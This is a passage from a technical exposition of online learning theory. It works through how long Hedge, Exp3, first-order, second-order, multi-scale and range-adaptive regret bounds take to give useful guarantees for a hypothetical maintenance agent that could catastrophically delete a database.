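Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, criticise sublinear regret because it allows any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as average regret goes to zero. They instead require total regret to go to zero as the run gets longer. In their model, the payoff of a round is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run. Regret is a mentor's chance of getting through the whole run minus the agent's.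 Their agent can meet this standard because it may ask the mentor what to do, and because they assume that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in similar ones. It therefore doesn't have to discover by trial which actions are disastrous. Hedge has no mentor, and it sees each action's loss only after choosing.

### The required horizon

A tolerance of one dollar per job is generous, since it lets the agent do worse than the best procedure by one routine error on every job. With ten procedures and M = 1,000,000, the required horizon is still about 1.15 × 10¹² rounds, which would take an agent making one decision per second about 36,500 years.

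At that point the average regret is at most one dollar, but the total regret may be 1.15 trillion dollars, the cost of 1.15 million deleted databases. In general, the bound at the required horizon allows $M\ln N/(2\varepsilon)$ excess catastrophes. A stricter tolerance raises this number because the run must be longer. With a tolerance of one cent per job, the company would have to wait 365 million years, and the bound would allow 115 million excess catastrophes.

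The maintenance agent normally has only bandit feedback, meaning it sees the loss of the action it takes but not of the others, so it needs more rounds. Orabona analyses a version of Exp3 that drops the forced exploration of the 2002 algorithm and guarantees an expected regret of at most $M\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$. The required number of rounds is then $2M^2N\ln N/\varepsilon^2$, which is $4N$ times the number for Hedge, or 40 times with ten actions.

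| Cost of a catastrophe, M | Rounds for Hedge | Time at one decision per second | Rounds for Exp3 | Time at one decision per second | Excess catastrophes allowed at Hedge's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,500 | 3.2 hours | 461,000 | 5.3 days | 115 |
| 10,000 | 115 million | 3.6 years | 4.6 billion | 146 years | 11,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.15 trillion | 36,500 years | 46 trillion | 1.46 million years | 1.15 million |

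*All figures are for ten actions and a tolerance of ε = 1.*

When the loss range M is a hundred dollars, the guarantee becomes useful within an afternoon or a week. Multiplying M by 100 makes the wait 10,000 times as long, so the same theorem can be useful for an agent that chooses advertisements but irrelevant for one that can delete a company's records.

The choice among the standard algorithms affects the wait much less than M does. Exp3's wait would be 3.4 times as long as the one in the table with the constant of 2.63 from its 2002 version. Orabona also gives a bandit algorithm, Tsallis-INF, whose bound has no logarithm of N. With the best learning rate, the bound is $2M\sqrt{2NT}$, which is smaller than Exp3's only if there are at least 55 actions. For ten procedures, the wait under this bound is 80 trillion rounds.

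Two simplifications in the Hedge calculation also shorten the wait. First, it assumes that the company knows the length of the run in advance. If the company doesn't, the bound roughly doubles, which makes the wait about four times as long, or 146,000 years. Second, it covers only the expected regret. If we add Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's margin for bad luck, with a failure probability of 1%, the average falls to one dollar after 6.7 trillion rounds, or about 213,000 years.

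### Would a fleet of agents shorten the wait?

Companies can run many copies of an agent. If the copies together made a million decisions per second and pooled everything they learned, they would reach 1.15 trillion rounds in about 13 days. The bound would still allow 1.15 million excess catastrophes, an average of one per second.

The 13 days also depend on an unrealistic assumption. In the repeated game, the learner sees the losses of one round before it chooses in the next, which at this speed means within a millionth of a second. Orabona discusses what happens if each loss arrives τ rounds late. The best possible regret then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\tau T}$. One method, which he credits to Weinberger and Ordentlich, runs τ + 1 copies of the algorithm that take turns. By the time a copy's next turn comes, the loss from its last turn has arrived, so the usual bound applies to each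 copy separately. Adding up the copies' bounds gives

$$M\sqrt{\frac{(\tau+1)\,T\ln N}{2}},$$

and the required horizon becomes τ + 1 times as long.

If feedback on a job arrives within a thousandth of a second, τ is 1,000 and the wait is about 36.5 years. If it takes a second, τ is a million and the wait is 36,500 years, the same as for a single agent. For a fleet this fast, the wait is roughly 1.15 trillion times the feedback delay, however many decisions the fleet makes per second. Someone might notice a deleted database only hours later. Parallel agents produce more rounds per second, but those rounds add little to a worst-case guarantee unless the feedback is equally fast.

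### Why one catastrophe per million rounds is not enough

A direct calculation gives a much shorter time. If the agent deletes the database once and otherwise does exactly as well as the comparator, its total regret is M and its average regret is M/T, which falls to ε after M/ε rounds. For the maintenance agent, that is a million rounds, or less than 12 days at one decision per second.

After those 12 days, the company is still a million dollars worse off, and the average loss has fallen only because it is divided by more rounds. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all of the theory of sequential decisions assumes that a learner can recover from any error, for instance because rewards are bounded. They object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Even if we accept that losses can be averaged over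 time, the plain calculation gives the wrong horizon for the guarantee.

It goes wrong by fixing the number of catastrophes at one. The bound allows $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$ of them, a number that grows while the company waits. After the million rounds that would absorb one catastrophe, it allows 1,073, and the average regret may still be 1,073 dollars. Absorbing those would take 1.073 billion rounds, but by then the bound allows about 35,000. The permitted number grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the process does end, at the point where

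$$T = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\times\frac{M\ln N}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The required horizon is the number of rounds needed to average away one catastrophe, multiplied by the number of catastrophes. Each factor contains one M, so the horizon contains M².

The second factor reflects regret that Hedge can actually suffer, not a proof that overestimates the losses. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, construct a sequence of losses between 0 and 1 on which tuned Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, has a regret of $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$ when N is even and T is large.

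In the maintenance example, this adversary divides the procedures into two groups of five. Every procedure in the first group deletes the database in odd rounds, and every procedure in the second does so in even rounds. After each odd round, Hedge puts slightly more weight on the second group, which is about to fail. The alternation continues until the last $T^{3/4}$ rounds, when the adversary spares the same procedure every time and makes the other nine fail.

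At the required horizon of 1.15 trillion rounds, Hedge's lean during the alternation is only about one in a million. This lean costs one dollar every second round, which adds up to the cost of 576,000 catastrophes. In the final phase, which lasts about 1.1 billion rounds, Hedge incurs another 576,000 catastrophes on average while it slowly moves its probability to the procedure that has become safe. The two phases together account for the full cost of 1.15 million catastrophes.

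Changing the learning rate during the run would not help much. Gravin and colleagues prove that even if the learner sets a new rate in every round, or draws it at random, some sequence of losses causes at least two thirds as much regret. Since the horizon scales with the square of the regret, it would still be at least four ninths as long.

For algorithms of any other kind, the coin-toss argument from the previous section gives a limit. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, put this argument in terms of random walks. A walker who steps left or right at each toss of a fair coin is typically about $\sqrt{T}$ steps from the start after $T$ tosses. The distance per toss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so it takes about $(M/\varepsilon)^2$ tosses to fall to $\varepsilon/M$. The luckiest of $N$ actions pulls ahead of the learner in the same way. Orabona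 and Pal's lower bound holds for runs of finite length, but its constants are loose, and it is positive only with tens of thousands of actions.

For ten actions, the earlier coin-toss calculation shows that any algorithm has a regret of at least about $0.77M\sqrt{T}$ on some sequence of losses. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an average regret below one dollar per round before 0.59 trillion rounds, or about 18,800 years. Exp3 guarantees it after 46 trillion rounds, so the shortest wait that a bandit algorithm could guarantee is between 0.59 trillion and 46 trillion rounds.

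In both sequences behind these limits, even the best procedure deletes the database in nearly half of all rounds. By the required horizon, the comparator in the alternating sequence has about 576 billion catastrophes, and Hedge has two more for every million of the comparator's. No company would keep running an agent that failed this often, but the long horizon is correct for a guarantee that covers every possible sequence, including these. Finer bounds can give shorter horizons when the comparator rarely fails.

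### How the tuned algorithm behaves

The same caution affects what Hedge does when losses are less extreme. Suppose the company plans a run of T = 1,000,000 jobs and tunes the learning rate accordingly. Then

$$\eta M = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln 10}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0043,$$

and a procedure that deletes the database loses about 0.4% of its weight, compared with 4% in the run of 10,000 rounds. Only after about 233 catastrophes has its weight fallen by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If all ten procedures started with equal weights, the agent even then picks it in almost 4% of rounds.

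Suppose one of ten procedures deletes the database every time and the other nine are harmless. Even with full information, Hedge runs the destructive procedure about 25 times on average before the probability of choosing it becomes negligible. If nine are destructive and one is harmless, Hedge runs a destructive procedure about 537 times on average. Both figures are well below the guaranteed limit of 1,073.

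Routine losses have hardly any effect at this learning rate. If a procedure costs a dollar more than the others in each of the million rounds, the extra cost adds up to one catastrophe and lowers the procedure's weight by the same 0.4% by the end of the run.

The agent is therefore almost unable to learn from routine errors. If one procedure costs nothing, the other nine cost a dollar each time and no catastrophe ever happens, the agent keeps choosing nearly at random and loses about 900,000 dollars. The same algorithm tuned to losses between 0 and 1 would lose about 537 dollars. The extra loss comes from tuning the algorithm for a possible million-dollar loss. The worst-case bound does not reveal it, because 900,000 dollars is less than the loss from one catastrophe.

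Over longer runs, the tuned learning rate is lower still. At the required horizon it equals $4\varepsilon/M^2$. For the maintenance agent, one deleted database then reduces a procedure's weight by 0.0004%, and it takes 250,000 of them to reduce it by a factor of e. But the run is now long enough for small differences to accumulate. A procedure that is worse than another by ε in every round ends up with its relative weight reduced by a factor of

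$$e^{\eta\varepsilon T} = e^{2\ln N} = N^2,$$

which is 100 for ten procedures. The required horizon is thus roughly the time that Hedge needs to act on a difference of one dollar per job when its learning rate has to allow for losses of a million.

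## Do finer bounds shorten the wait?

The required horizon grows with M² because the guarantee has to cover sequences in which even the best procedure deletes the database in about half of all rounds. A company that expects at least one of its procedures to be reliable would want a guarantee that makes use of this. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2008) sorts regret bounds by what they depend on. A zero-order bound, such as Hedge's $M\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$, depends only on the number of rounds and the loss range. First-order bounds have a sum of the actual losses in their main term, and second-order bounds have a sum of squares.

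### Bounds in the best action's own loss

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a simple forecasting problem to show why one reliable action helps so much. Ten advisers predict yes or no in every round, and one of them is never wrong, but the forecaster doesn't know which. The forecaster follows the majority of the advisers who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever this majority is wrong, the forecaster drops at least half of the remaining advisers. The forecaster therefore makes at most three mistakes (log₂ 10, rounded down), however many rounds there are.

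The maintenance agent can't take a vote, because it has to run one particular procedure. Hedge nevertheless has a similar guarantee, which follows from changing one step of its proof. Hoeffding's lemma adds $\eta^2M^2/8$ in every round, even if the learner loses nothing in that round. But the curve $e^{-\eta x}$ is convex, so between 0 and M it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints. Using that line instead of Hoeffding's lemma gives

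$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \leq -\frac{1-e^{-\eta M}}{M}\,\bar\ell_t,$$

where $\bar\ell_t$ is again the learner's expected loss. A round without loss now adds nothing. The lower limit on the total weight, which comes from the comparator's loss L*, stays the same, and combining the two limits gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell_t \leq \frac{M\left(\eta L^* + \ln N\right)}{1-e^{-\eta M}}.$$

With $\eta M = \ln\left(1+\sqrt{2M\ln N/L^*}\right)$, the regret is at most

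$$\sqrt{2L^*M\ln N} + M\ln N.$$

Suppose the agent's best procedure never deletes the database and costs 50 cents per job, so that L* = T/2. The bound then falls to one dollar per job after about 2.62 M ln N rounds, or 6 million. At one decision per second, that takes 70 days, compared with 36,500 years for the standard bound. The wait is now proportional to M. The agent loses at most 9 million dollars over the 70 days, so it causes at most nine catastrophes on average. Over its 36,500 years, the standard bound allows 1.15 million catastrophes.

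The agent also reacts much more strongly to a catastrophe. A procedure that deletes the database loses 55% of its weight, compared with 0.0004% under the tuning for the standard horizon.

Most of the improvement disappears if even the best procedure fails regularly:

| Catastrophes of the best procedure | Rounds until the bound is one dollar per job | Time at one decision per second |
|---|---|---|
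| None | 6.0 million | 70 days |
| One per million rounds | 11 million | 128 days |
| One per thousand rounds | 4.6 billion | 146 years |
| One every second round | 2.3 trillion | 73,000 years |

*Ten actions, M = 1,000,000, and a loss of 0.5 in every other round.*

If the best procedure fails at a fixed rate, L* contains a factor of M, and the horizon again grows with M². In the last row, the first-order bound takes twice as long as the standard one because its constant is slightly worse. A stricter tolerance also lengthens the wait. With a flawless procedure that costs 50 cents per job, guaranteeing an average regret of one cent takes 744 years.

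The tuned learning rate depends on L*, which is unknown until the last round ends. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe two ways around this. The simpler one is to set η = 1/M, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.58 L* + 1.58 M ln N. In the example, this bound reaches one dollar per job after 5.1 million rounds, but it never falls below 29 cents per job. It reaches one dollar slightly sooner than the tuned formula because Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi loosened that formula to simplify it. The other way is to adjust η during the run, using the loss of the currently best action. This doubles the main term and lengthens the wait to more than 13.4 million rounds, or 155 days.

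The company still needs to know M to use either method. It also can't be sure at the start how long the wait will be, because it doesn't know whether any of the ten procedures is flawless.

### Bounds in the spread of each round

A first-order bound includes every loss of the comparator, even unavoidable ones such as those from a data centre outage. If an outage occurs in one round in a thousand, L* is about 1,000 dollars per job, and the first-order wait is 146 years even for an otherwise perfect procedure. Second-order bounds can avoid this by using the effective range of each round.

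Hoeffding's lemma assumes the worst possible variance, M²/4, in every round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi instead keep the actual variance of the loss of the randomly drawn action. In a round where the ten losses differ by at most $\rho_t$, this variance is at most $\rho_t^2/4$. The resulting bound is

$$R_T \leq 2\sqrt{\ln N\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t^2} + 4M\ln N + (e-2)M.$$

Suppose that in a single round some procedures delete the database and others don't, while in all other rounds the losses differ by at most a dollar. The sum of squares is then M² plus about one per round. For the first several million rounds, we can ignore the routine rounds because M² = 10¹² is so much larger. The three terms come to 3.03M, 9.21M and 0.72M, a total of 12.96M, so the bound falls to one dollar per job after about 13 million rounds, or 150 days.

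Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improve the constants. If V is the sum of the variances over all rounds, their bound is

$$4\sqrt{V\ln N} + 2M\ln N + \frac{M}{2},$$

which shortens the wait in the example to 8.1 million rounds, or 94 days. With a hundred catastrophic rounds instead of one, it would be 35 million rounds. If one round in a thousand is catastrophic for some procedures but not for others, the wait is proportional to M² again and lasts about 290 years.

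The sum of squared ranges can be misleading when only one procedure is defective. If that procedure deletes the database every time and the others are harmless, every round has a range of M, and the bound in terms of ranges is worse than the standard one. The variance is smaller, because it depends on the agent's own probabilities. A procedure that the agent runs with a probability of one in a billion adds at most 1,000 to V per round, while one that it runs half the time adds M²/4, or 250 billion. The disadvantage is that V depends on how the algorithm behaves, so the company can't read it off the losses alone. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore use it to derive a bound whose main term has the order of

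$$\sqrt{L^*\left(M-\frac{L^*}{T}\right)\ln N}.$$

This is essentially the first-order bound, and the algorithm doesn't need to know L* in advance.

The version with the constants above requires the largest possible range as an input. Its learning rate starts at 1/M and falls only when the accumulated variance becomes large, which takes at least eleven rounds of maximal variance. Until then, a procedure loses 63% of its weight when it deletes the database. Routine errors also reduce a procedure's weight. If one procedure costs a dollar more than another in every round, its weight relative to the other falls by 63% in a million rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give a version that estimates the range as it runs, which is useful when no one knows the largest possible loss.

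Another second-order bound uses the squares of the comparator's own losses. Their algorithm, prod, multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\ell_t(i)$ instead of $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$. The logarithm of this factor is at least $-\eta\ell_t(i)-\eta^2\ell_t(i)^2$ as long as η is at most 1/(2M). The proof therefore charges for the squares of the losses that the comparator actually suffered. If Q is a known upper limit on the sum of those squares, the regret is at most

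$$\max\left\{2\sqrt{Q\ln N},\; 4M\ln N\right\}.$$

For a flawless procedure that costs 50 cents per job, Q is only T/4, so the second term, 4M ln N, is the larger one, and the wait for a tolerance of one dollar is 9.2 million rounds. This is longer than the first-order wait. For a tolerance of one cent, the wait is much shorter than the first-order one, at 29 years instead of 744, because the first-order bound multiplies every routine loss by M under the square root, while this bound only squares it. The comparator could have nine catastrophes without making the bound larger, since 4M ln N would still be the larger term.

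These figures all concern the expected regret. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the actual regret can exceed it by an amount of order $\sqrt{V\ln(T/\delta)} + M\ln(T/\delta)$, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. For 8.1 million rounds and δ = 1%, the second term alone is about 20M if we ignore constants, so the allowance for this excess is larger than the bound on the expected regret.

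### Why a term of order M ln N remains

Each of these bounds contains M multiplied by ln N, even when the best action loses nothing. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi state that this term is necessary. We can see why by reversing the majority-vote argument and letting the adversary eliminate actions.

Suppose two of the agent's ten procedures delete the database in every round. In the first round, the adversary picks four of the other eight at random and makes them delete it in that round and every later one. In the second round it does the same to two of the remaining four, and in the third to one of the last two. The one procedure left never deletes the database.

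The learner has at least a 50% chance of a catastrophe in each of the three rounds. If it picks a procedure that has already failed, a catastrophe is certain. If it picks one that hasn't, that procedure is equally likely to be in the half that fails this round or the half that doesn't. Full information doesn't help, since earlier rounds reveal nothing about the next random choice. On average, the learner suffers at least 1.5 catastrophes, and it has at most a 1/8 chance of avoiding them in all three rounds. As with the coin tosses, some particular sequence of losses must be at least as bad as the average.

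With N actions, the adversary can do this ⌊log₂ N⌋ times, so the expected number of catastrophes is at least ⌊log₂ N⌋/2, even though a flawless action exists. With a thousand actions, the learner suffers at least 4.5 catastrophes on average, and its chance of avoiding them all is at most 1 in 512.

The adversary can do slightly better by eliminating one procedure at a time, as in the earlier ten-round cycles. If it stops after nine rounds, one procedure remains flawless, and the learner expects at least 1.93 catastrophes. The first-order bound for a flawless action with no routine losses is M ln N, or 2.30M, so it can't be improved much.

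Therefore, if any procedure might turn out to be catastrophic, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below one dollar per job in fewer than 1.93 million rounds, or 22 days. The 70-day wait from the first-order bound is about three times as long. In this construction, all of the learner's catastrophes happen in the first nine rounds, and the rest of the 22 days only brings the average down.

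### A separate scale for each action

The halving adversary is allowed to make any of the ten procedures delete the database, but the company may know that some of them can't. For instance, one might have permission only to read the database, so that its worst error costs a dollar. The bounds so far don't use this knowledge, because they apply one loss range to all actions.

Bubeck, Devanur and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-scale Online Learning and its Applications to Online Auctions*, give each action i its own range $c_i$. They study a seller who doesn't know what buyers will pay. A price of 5 dollars earns either 5 dollars or nothing, so its range is 5 dollars, even if the seller is also considering a price of 10,000. With a standard algorithm, adding the higher price weakens the guarantee for every price. A multi-scale guarantee instead limits the regret against each action in proportion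 to that action's own range.

Their algorithm updates the probabilities in two steps. Written for losses instead of earnings, it first shrinks every probability according to the loss as a share of the action's range:

$$w_i = p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)/c_i}.$$

It then finds the number λ for which the corrected weights add up to 1:

$$p_{t+1}(i) = w_i\,e^{\lambda/c_i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,e^{\lambda/c_i} = 1.$$

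The correction here is much stronger for actions with a small range, whereas Hedge would multiply all the weights by the same factor at this point.

Suppose the agent chooses with equal probability between a safe procedure with a loss range of one dollar and a risky one with a loss range of a million dollars, and η is 0.1. If the risky procedure deletes the database, the first step reduces its weight from 50% to 45.2%, and the second step gives nearly all of the missing 4.8 percentage points to the safe procedure. If instead the safe procedure makes a one-dollar error, the first step also reduces its weight to 45.2%, but the second step restores almost all of it. The agent's probability of choosing the risky procedure then rises by only one part in ten million.

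Bubeck and colleagues derive these steps from a weighted entropy,

$$F(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,p_i\ln p_i.$$

In each round, the algorithm chooses new probabilities that would have done well on the latest losses without being too far from the old ones, as measured by F. Because of the weights $c_i$, a change in the probability of a risky action counts as a million times larger than the same change for a safe one.

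The starting probabilities also depend on the ranges. With one safe procedure and nine risky ones, each risky procedure starts with a probability of one in ten million. If all nine deleted the database in the first round, the expected loss would be 90 cents.

Bubeck and colleagues compare upper and lower limits for losses of either sign, where an action with range c may lose or gain up to c in a round. The dollar figures are for an action with a range of one dollar, when the other nine have a range of M and both T and M are one million:

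| | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bound | $M\sqrt{T\ln N}$, 1.5 billion dollars | $M\sqrt{TN}$, 3.2 billion dollars |
| Multi-scale bound | $c\sqrt{T\ln(NM)}$, 4,000 dollars | $c\sqrt{TNM\ln(NTM)}$, 17 million dollars |
| Multi-scale lower limit | $c\sqrt{T\ln N}$, 1,500 dollars | $c\sqrt{TNM}$, 3.2 million dollars |

*Constants omitted.*

With full information, M appears only inside a logarithm. After a million rounds the agent has lost about 4,000 dollars more than the safe procedure would have, or 0.4 cents per job. If the safe procedure costs nothing, this allows an expected 0.004 catastrophes over the whole run. The halving argument doesn't apply, because the adversary can't eliminate the safe procedure.

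If the safe procedure costs a dollar each time, the same bound permits more, because savings on routine costs can offset a catastrophe. The agent could save nearly a million dollars by using the other procedures, have one catastrophe, and still be within 4,000 dollars of the safe procedure's total.

An agent that always chose the safe procedure would have zero regret against it without any algorithm. The point of learning is to find out whether a risky procedure is better, but the multi-scale guarantee against a risky procedure is about 4,000M, weaker than Hedge's 1,073M for a run of this length. The multi-scale guarantee falls to one dollar per job only after some 16 trillion rounds, or about 500,000 years. Always choosing the safe procedure keeps the average regret at or below one dollar from the first round, because the maintenance agent's losses are never negative and a risky procedure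 can therefore save at most a dollar per job. Multi-scale learning is more useful if a risky procedure can also bring a large gain, for instance by preventing a million-dollar outage.

The guarantee also depends on the ranges being right. The algorithm starts by giving a probability above 99.9999% to the procedure that the company has declared safe. If misconfigured permissions let that procedure delete the database, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent runs the procedure almost every time at first. Other multi-scale methods also need correct ranges in advance, including one that Orabona covers and the algorithm in *Parameter-free online learning via model selection* (2018). The 2018 paper notes that the analysis becomes delicate when ranges differ by orders of magnitude, because extra terms proportional to the ranges can spoil the bound.

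The weighted entropy also solved a problem with the second-order bounds. To get the best bound in terms of a comparator's squared losses, prod needs a learning rate suited to that comparator, but different comparators call for different rates. Researchers had called this "impossible tuning". Chen, Luo and Wei (2021), in *Impossible Tuning Made Possible*, give each action its own learning rate within the weighted entropy and add a correction proportional to its squared loss. For losses up to M, their regret against every action i at once has the order of

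$$\sqrt{\ln(NT)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i)^2} + M\ln(NT).$$

The learner needs no estimate of the squared losses beforehand. The additive term remains, and it is unavoidable if every action could cause a catastrophe.

### What if the agent sees only its own losses?

In the table above, bandit feedback raises the multi-scale bound for the safe procedure from thousands of dollars to millions. To keep its total loss close to the safe procedure's, the learner can run the risky procedures only very rarely, so it learns little about them.

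Bubeck and colleagues prove the lower limit with two procedures. The safe one always costs nothing, and the risky one either gains or loses a million dollars each time. When T and M are both one million, the risky one has a 37.5% chance of a gain in a bad environment and a 62.5% chance in a good one, so each use loses 250,000 dollars on average in the bad environment and earns 250,000 dollars on average in the good one.

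Suppose the learner keeps its regret against the safe procedure below 125,000 dollars in the bad environment. It can then run the risky procedure only 0.5 times on average in a million rounds. That is too few runs to tell the environments apart, so the learner also uses the safe procedure most of the time in the good environment and misses the gains. Its regret against the risky procedure there exceeds 125,000M. With full information, the learner would observe the risky procedure's result in every round and could identify the environment within a few dozen rounds.

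The lower limit shows that no bandit learner can keep its regret small, relative to each action's range, against all actions at once, so it doesn't force every bandit learner to lose millions compared with the safe procedure. Chen and colleagues point out that the limit also rules out a bandit version of their own bound.

First-order bounds do carry over to bandit feedback, at a price. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore report that existing algorithms achieve a regret of order

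$$\sqrt{L^*MN\ln N} + MN\ln(NT)$$

when the adversary fixes the losses in advance. They prove that no bandit algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors if all it knows is L*. If we set the unstated constants to 1, the wait for the maintenance agent with a flawless 50-cent procedure is about 270 million rounds, or nearly nine years, compared with 70 days under full information.

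Some of this increase is unavoidable. Suppose one procedure is flawless and the other nine always delete the database. A learner with full information has at most one catastrophe, because it knows after the first round which procedure to use. A bandit learner has to try them one at a time, and it deletes the database 4.5 times on average before it finds the right one.

An agent can realistically see the catastrophes that other actions would have caused when the outcome doesn't depend on its action. In the pricing problem, a buyer who submits a bid reveals what every possible price would have earned, whereas a buyer who only accepts or refuses a posted price doesn't. Feedback can also be missing where it is needed. In the foreword to Orabona's textbook, Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter that gets user feedback only on messages that reached the inbox, so if it blocks an important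 message, it may never receive a correction.

Partial information about the other actions can help. Thune and Seldin use one extra observation per round, but rough estimates of the losses may also be enough. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir (2017), in *Bandit Regret Scaling with the Effective Loss Range*, show that with such estimates, or with advance knowledge of one action's loss, a bandit learner's regret can depend on the effective range instead of the full range. Their method also avoids actions that are predictably bad. As under full information, though, assuming a small effective range rules out catastrophes that a different choice would have avoided.

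The company could get full information by running all ten procedures on copies of the database. This takes ten trial runs per job and reveals only damage that shows up in the copies. A procedure that deletes records would fail visibly, but one that sends customer data to an outsider, or damages a backup system that the company didn't copy, might look harmless. If the trial runs are reliable, the company can do them before the job instead of afterwards and choose a procedure that passed, so it no longer needs the regret bound to protect the database.

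## What if no largest loss is known?

Nearly every bound so far requires the company to state M before the agent starts, which it may not be able to do. The million dollars for a deleted database might leave out lawsuits, or an update might give the agent access to systems that nobody has valued. If a largest loss exists but the company doesn't know it, an algorithm can estimate it as the agent runs, but this leads to some extra catastrophes. If losses have no limit, no algorithm can guarantee small regret without some other restriction, such as a limit on the average square of the losses.

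### A limit that exists but is unknown

*Lipschitz Adaptivity with Multiple Learning Rates in Online Learning* (Mhammedi, Koolen and van Erven, 2019) discusses two algorithms that need the loss range as an input. Overestimating the range by a factor of c wastes data by a factor of c, while underestimating it can make the algorithms fail completely. The simplest remedy is to start with a low estimate of the range, then double it and restart the algorithm whenever a loss exceeds it.

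Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues manage without restarts. Their version of Hedge keeps the learning rate at or below 1/E, where E is the largest spread between two actions' losses in any round so far, rounded up to a power of two. With V again standing for the sum of the variances, the regret is at most

$$4\sqrt{V\ln N} + 4M\ln N + 6M.$$

When a loss sets a new record, the learning rate is too high for it, so the proof adds the whole new range to the regret bound for that round. Because the estimates are powers of two, these additions total at most 4M, however many records there are. With ten actions, the last two terms come to 15.2M, compared with 5.1M when the range is known in advance. In the earlier example with a single catastrophic round, the time needed to reach an average regret of one dollar grows from 94 days to 211.

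Cutkosky (2019), in *Artificial Constraints and Lipschitz Hints for Unconstrained Online Learning*, found a more general method, which converts an algorithm that needs a limit on the next loss into one that doesn't. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, present it for a finite list of actions. Let $H_t$ be the largest loss of any action up to and including round t. The method passes the algorithm a shrunken version of each loss:

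$$\tilde\ell_t(i) = \ell_t(i)\,\frac{H_{t-1}}{H_t}.$$

If no loss in a round exceeds the old record, the two maxima are equal and the losses stay the same. When a round sets a new record, all its losses shrink by the same factor, so that the largest equals the old record. The algorithm therefore never receives a loss above $H_{t-1}$, which is available before it chooses.

The learner still suffers the true losses, so we have to add back what the shrinking removed. In round t this is at most

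$$H_t\left(1 - \frac{H_{t-1}}{H_t}\right) = H_t - H_{t-1}.$$

When we add up the rounds, the intermediate records cancel, leaving only the last, $H_T$. If losses are never negative, shrinking them cannot raise the comparator's total, so the true regret is at most the regret on the shrunken losses plus $H_T$.

Suppose the maintenance agent works for 100,000 rounds without a loss above one dollar, and then one of its procedures deletes the database, which costs the company a million dollars. The algorithm receives this as a loss of one dollar, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. The other 999,999 dollars go into the additive term. If the database is deleted again, the loss no longer exceeds the largest one so far, so the algorithm receives it in full.

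Mhammedi and colleagues say clipping adds about one round's worth of regret, "a negligible lower-order constant". That is reasonable when about a dollar is at stake in every round, but here one round can lose as much as a million others. Their range-adaptive algorithm also adds further terms to the bound, which come to at least 34M for ten actions. It restarts whenever the range has grown by a factor larger than roughly the number of rounds so far. They expect such jumps to be rare after the first few rounds, but a first deletion after 100,000 routine rounds would be one, and the restart would discard everything the agent had learned about routine losses.

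For decisions that are numbers, the extra regret depends on how far the learner can move. In a set of diameter D with gradients up to G, Cutkosky's bound has an extra term of order DG. If the learner may pick any number at all, a single steep loss could arrive when its choice is arbitrarily far from the best one, so Cutkosky confines it to numbers between $-\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{T}$. An unexpectedly steep loss then adds at most about $G\sqrt{T}$ to the regret. A comparator u outside this interval has $T < u^2$, so the regret against it is at most about $G|u|T$, which is less than $G|u|^3$. This last bound does not grow with the length of the run, but it can be enormous if the best decision is a large number.

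An additive term of order M is not unique to the case where M is unknown, since a term of order M ln N remains even when the learner knows M. Not knowing M mainly affects when the company can calculate its guarantee. A range-adaptive bound holds for every M, but the company cannot convert it to dollars until it knows how bad the worst round was. After the 100,000 routine rounds, the formula of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gives a regret of at most 975 dollars. One round later, after the first deletion, the same formula can give 18 million dollars. Both figures are correct for the rounds they cover, but the company could not have predicted the second from the first.

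### When each loss can dwarf the last

If losses have no limit, regret per round stops being a useful measure, because a single round can outweigh any number of earlier ones. V'yugin (2018), in *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using the Follow Perturbed Leader*, divides regret by the volume of the game instead. The volume adds up the largest loss of each round, starting from a constant $v_0$:

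$$v_t = v_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\max_i |\ell_s(i)|.$$

The scaled fluctuation is the share of the volume that the latest round contributed:

$$\mathrm{fluc}(t) = \frac{v_t - v_{t-1}}{v_t}.$$

If the worst procedure costs $1 in each of 100,000 rounds and a deletion then costs $1,000,000, the volume rises from $100,000 to $1,100,000. The fluctuation is 91%, the deletion's share of the new volume.

V'yugin proves that no learner can guarantee small expected regret relative to the volume when fluctuations stay this large. For any learner and any κ between 0 and 1, there are losses for two actions such that, in every round, the fluctuation is at least 1 − κ and the expected regret is at least (1 − κ)/2 times the volume.

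The adversary starts with $v_0 = 1$ and in each round prepares a loss of $m_t = 4v_{t-1}/\kappa$. It assigns this loss to an action that the learner takes with a probability of at least one half, and gives the other action a loss of zero. The learner's expected loss in that round alone is at least $m_t/2$. The action that escaped has a total loss of at most $v_{t-1}$, because all its losses came in earlier rounds. The new volume is $v_{t-1} + m_t$, so the regret as a share of the volume is at least

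$$\frac{m_t/2 - v_{t-1}}{v_{t-1}+m_t} = \frac{2/\kappa - 1}{1 + 4/\kappa} = \frac{2-\kappa}{4+\kappa} \geq \frac{1-\kappa}{2}.$$

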